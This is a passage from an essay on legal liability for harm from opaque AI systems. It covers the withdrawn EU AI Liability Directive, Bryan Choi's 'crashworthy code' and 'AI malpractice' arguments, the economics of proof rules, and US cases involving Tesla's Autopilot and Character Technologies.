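In 2023, the health law scholars Mindy Duffourc and Sara Gerke argued that the EU's proposals at the time left gaps, and that patients injured by opaque medical AI might be unable to win a lawsuit against either the manufacturer or the hospital. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, has also argued that opacity calls for special rules.

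One proposal that Duffourc and Gerke studied was the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission published in September 2022. It covered claims of carelessness, for example against a hospital that ignored instructions to have a doctor check every scan. If a claimant proved the carelessness, and it had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would in some cases presume that it had caused that output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

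Part of the case for such a directive is about which harms the law covers, and has little to do with explaining networks. The new product liability directive covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. An injured driver therefore has much less need of a second directive than someone who loses a job opportunity because a network ranked their application unfairly. The job applicant would have to rely on other laws, and might struggle to prove what the network did.

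An analysis on the legal website Lawfare argues, by contrast, that ordinary product liability law can adapt to AI. History offers some support, since courts found ways to handle exploding bottles, medicines with uncertain effects and Toyota's software without first requiring a complete explanation. But these precedents are less reassuring for people who cannot afford to sue. Toyota's opponents could spread the cost of 18 months of expert work across many claims, while a single patient would have to bear it alone.

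Bryan Choi, an American law professor, thinks the main legal difficulty comes from software in general. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), he argues that software is too complex for anyone to remove every error, so courts should ask whether its makers limited the harm when it failed, rather than expect it never to fail. He borrows this idea from American car cases of the 1960s, in which courts began to hold manufacturers responsible for designs that made injuries worse in a crash, even if those designs had not caused the crash.

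Choi's approach suits the Toyota case. A court could have found that the monitor chip should cut the engine's power whenever the driver brakes, without deciding which bug had stopped Task X. After NASA's study, the US Department of Transportation considered requiring such a brake override in all cars. For the car that brakes at shadows, a court could ask why the manufacturer had not limited the braking force when only one camera detected an obstacle. The approach is less helpful when nobody can limit the damage after the error, as with a missed tumour.

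In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi asks whether courts should judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors. He had earlier favoured a similar approach for software developers, who disagree about what good practice requires. He now argues that AI development differs in ways that may make common standards easier to agree on. If he is right, a court might find it easier to judge how a company collected its data and tested its network than how it designed a large hand-written program. The network's opacity would then matter less, because the court could examine the developers' work without interpreting the weights.

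### What liability does to safety

Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2023), ask which liability rules would minimise the costs of harm from AI. They consider how hard it is to prove fault and causation when producers cannot easily foresee errors and nobody has clearly defined what users should monitor. The economic aim is to place liability where it encourages worthwhile precautions.

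An invented example shows why rules of proof affect those precautions. Suppose that a company can spend $1 million on better testing, which would reduce the harm from its network from $5 million to $2 million. If it has to pay for a share q of the harm, the testing is worth buying when

q × ($5 million − $2 million) > $1 million

so the company will do it only if it expects to pay for more than a third of the harm. If opacity prevents most victims from proving their cases, q may be too low. A presumption that raises q from 10% to 50% would make the testing worthwhile.

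If courts presume too readily that a car caused an accident, the manufacturer will also pay for accidents that the car did not cause, such as those in which drivers press the wrong pedal. Studying the car's neural network would not prevent these accidents, so the extra payments would mostly raise the price of the car. But if the manufacturer can rebut the presumption, it has a reason to install a recorder that shows which pedal the driver pressed. A rebuttable presumption therefore seems better than automatic liability, at least where recording the evidence is cheap.

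### American courts and AI

In many American states, someone who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. For a trained network in a car, the alternative could be a later version, a second sensor or a limit on when drivers may use the network. The claimant does not have to find the faulty weights, but does have to consider the alternative's side effects. Suppose another network would prevent 40 injuries a year from false braking but cause 10 more by failing to brake for pedestrians. A jury would have to compare the severity of the injuries as well as their number.

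Some recent cases have been argued without addressing what happens inside a network. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been looking for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The claimants argued mainly that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had done too little to keep them attentive. Access to evidence also mattered. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, but an expert working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer.

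In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character Technologies to proceed. Her 14-year-old son had used the company's chatbot heavily before his suicide. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product when the claims concerned its design. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design had caused his death or what his mother would have had to prove about the network.

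### Rulings that would settle the dispute

No court has yet applied the new European presumptions, and the first important rulings are probably years away. The most informative rulings would concern two similar accidents, one involving hand-written code and the other a trained network. If courts found proof excessively difficult in both cases and demanded about the same evidence, that would support the view that complexity matters more than machine learning. If claimants kept losing only the network cases, even with full disclosure and good experts, the argument for special rules would be much stronger.

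The Court of Justice will also need to decide what makes a defect "likely". A driver with no recording might show that cars with the same network brake falsely twice as often as other cars. If a defect causes all of the excess, it accounts for about half of the false braking in those cars, which puts the driver's case on the borderline. A ruling that such figures can be enough would help many people who can't afford to have a network examined. If the court instead requires evidence about the driver's own accident, recordings and the money to interpret them will become much more important.

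The court may also have to decide whether a manufacturer can use the defence of an undiscoverable defect when its network fails in a scene that nobody thought to test. Allowing this defence will benefit companies that don't understand their own networks. If the court rejects it, companies will have to pay for failures they could not explain or foresee, and will probably add the cost to the price of the car.
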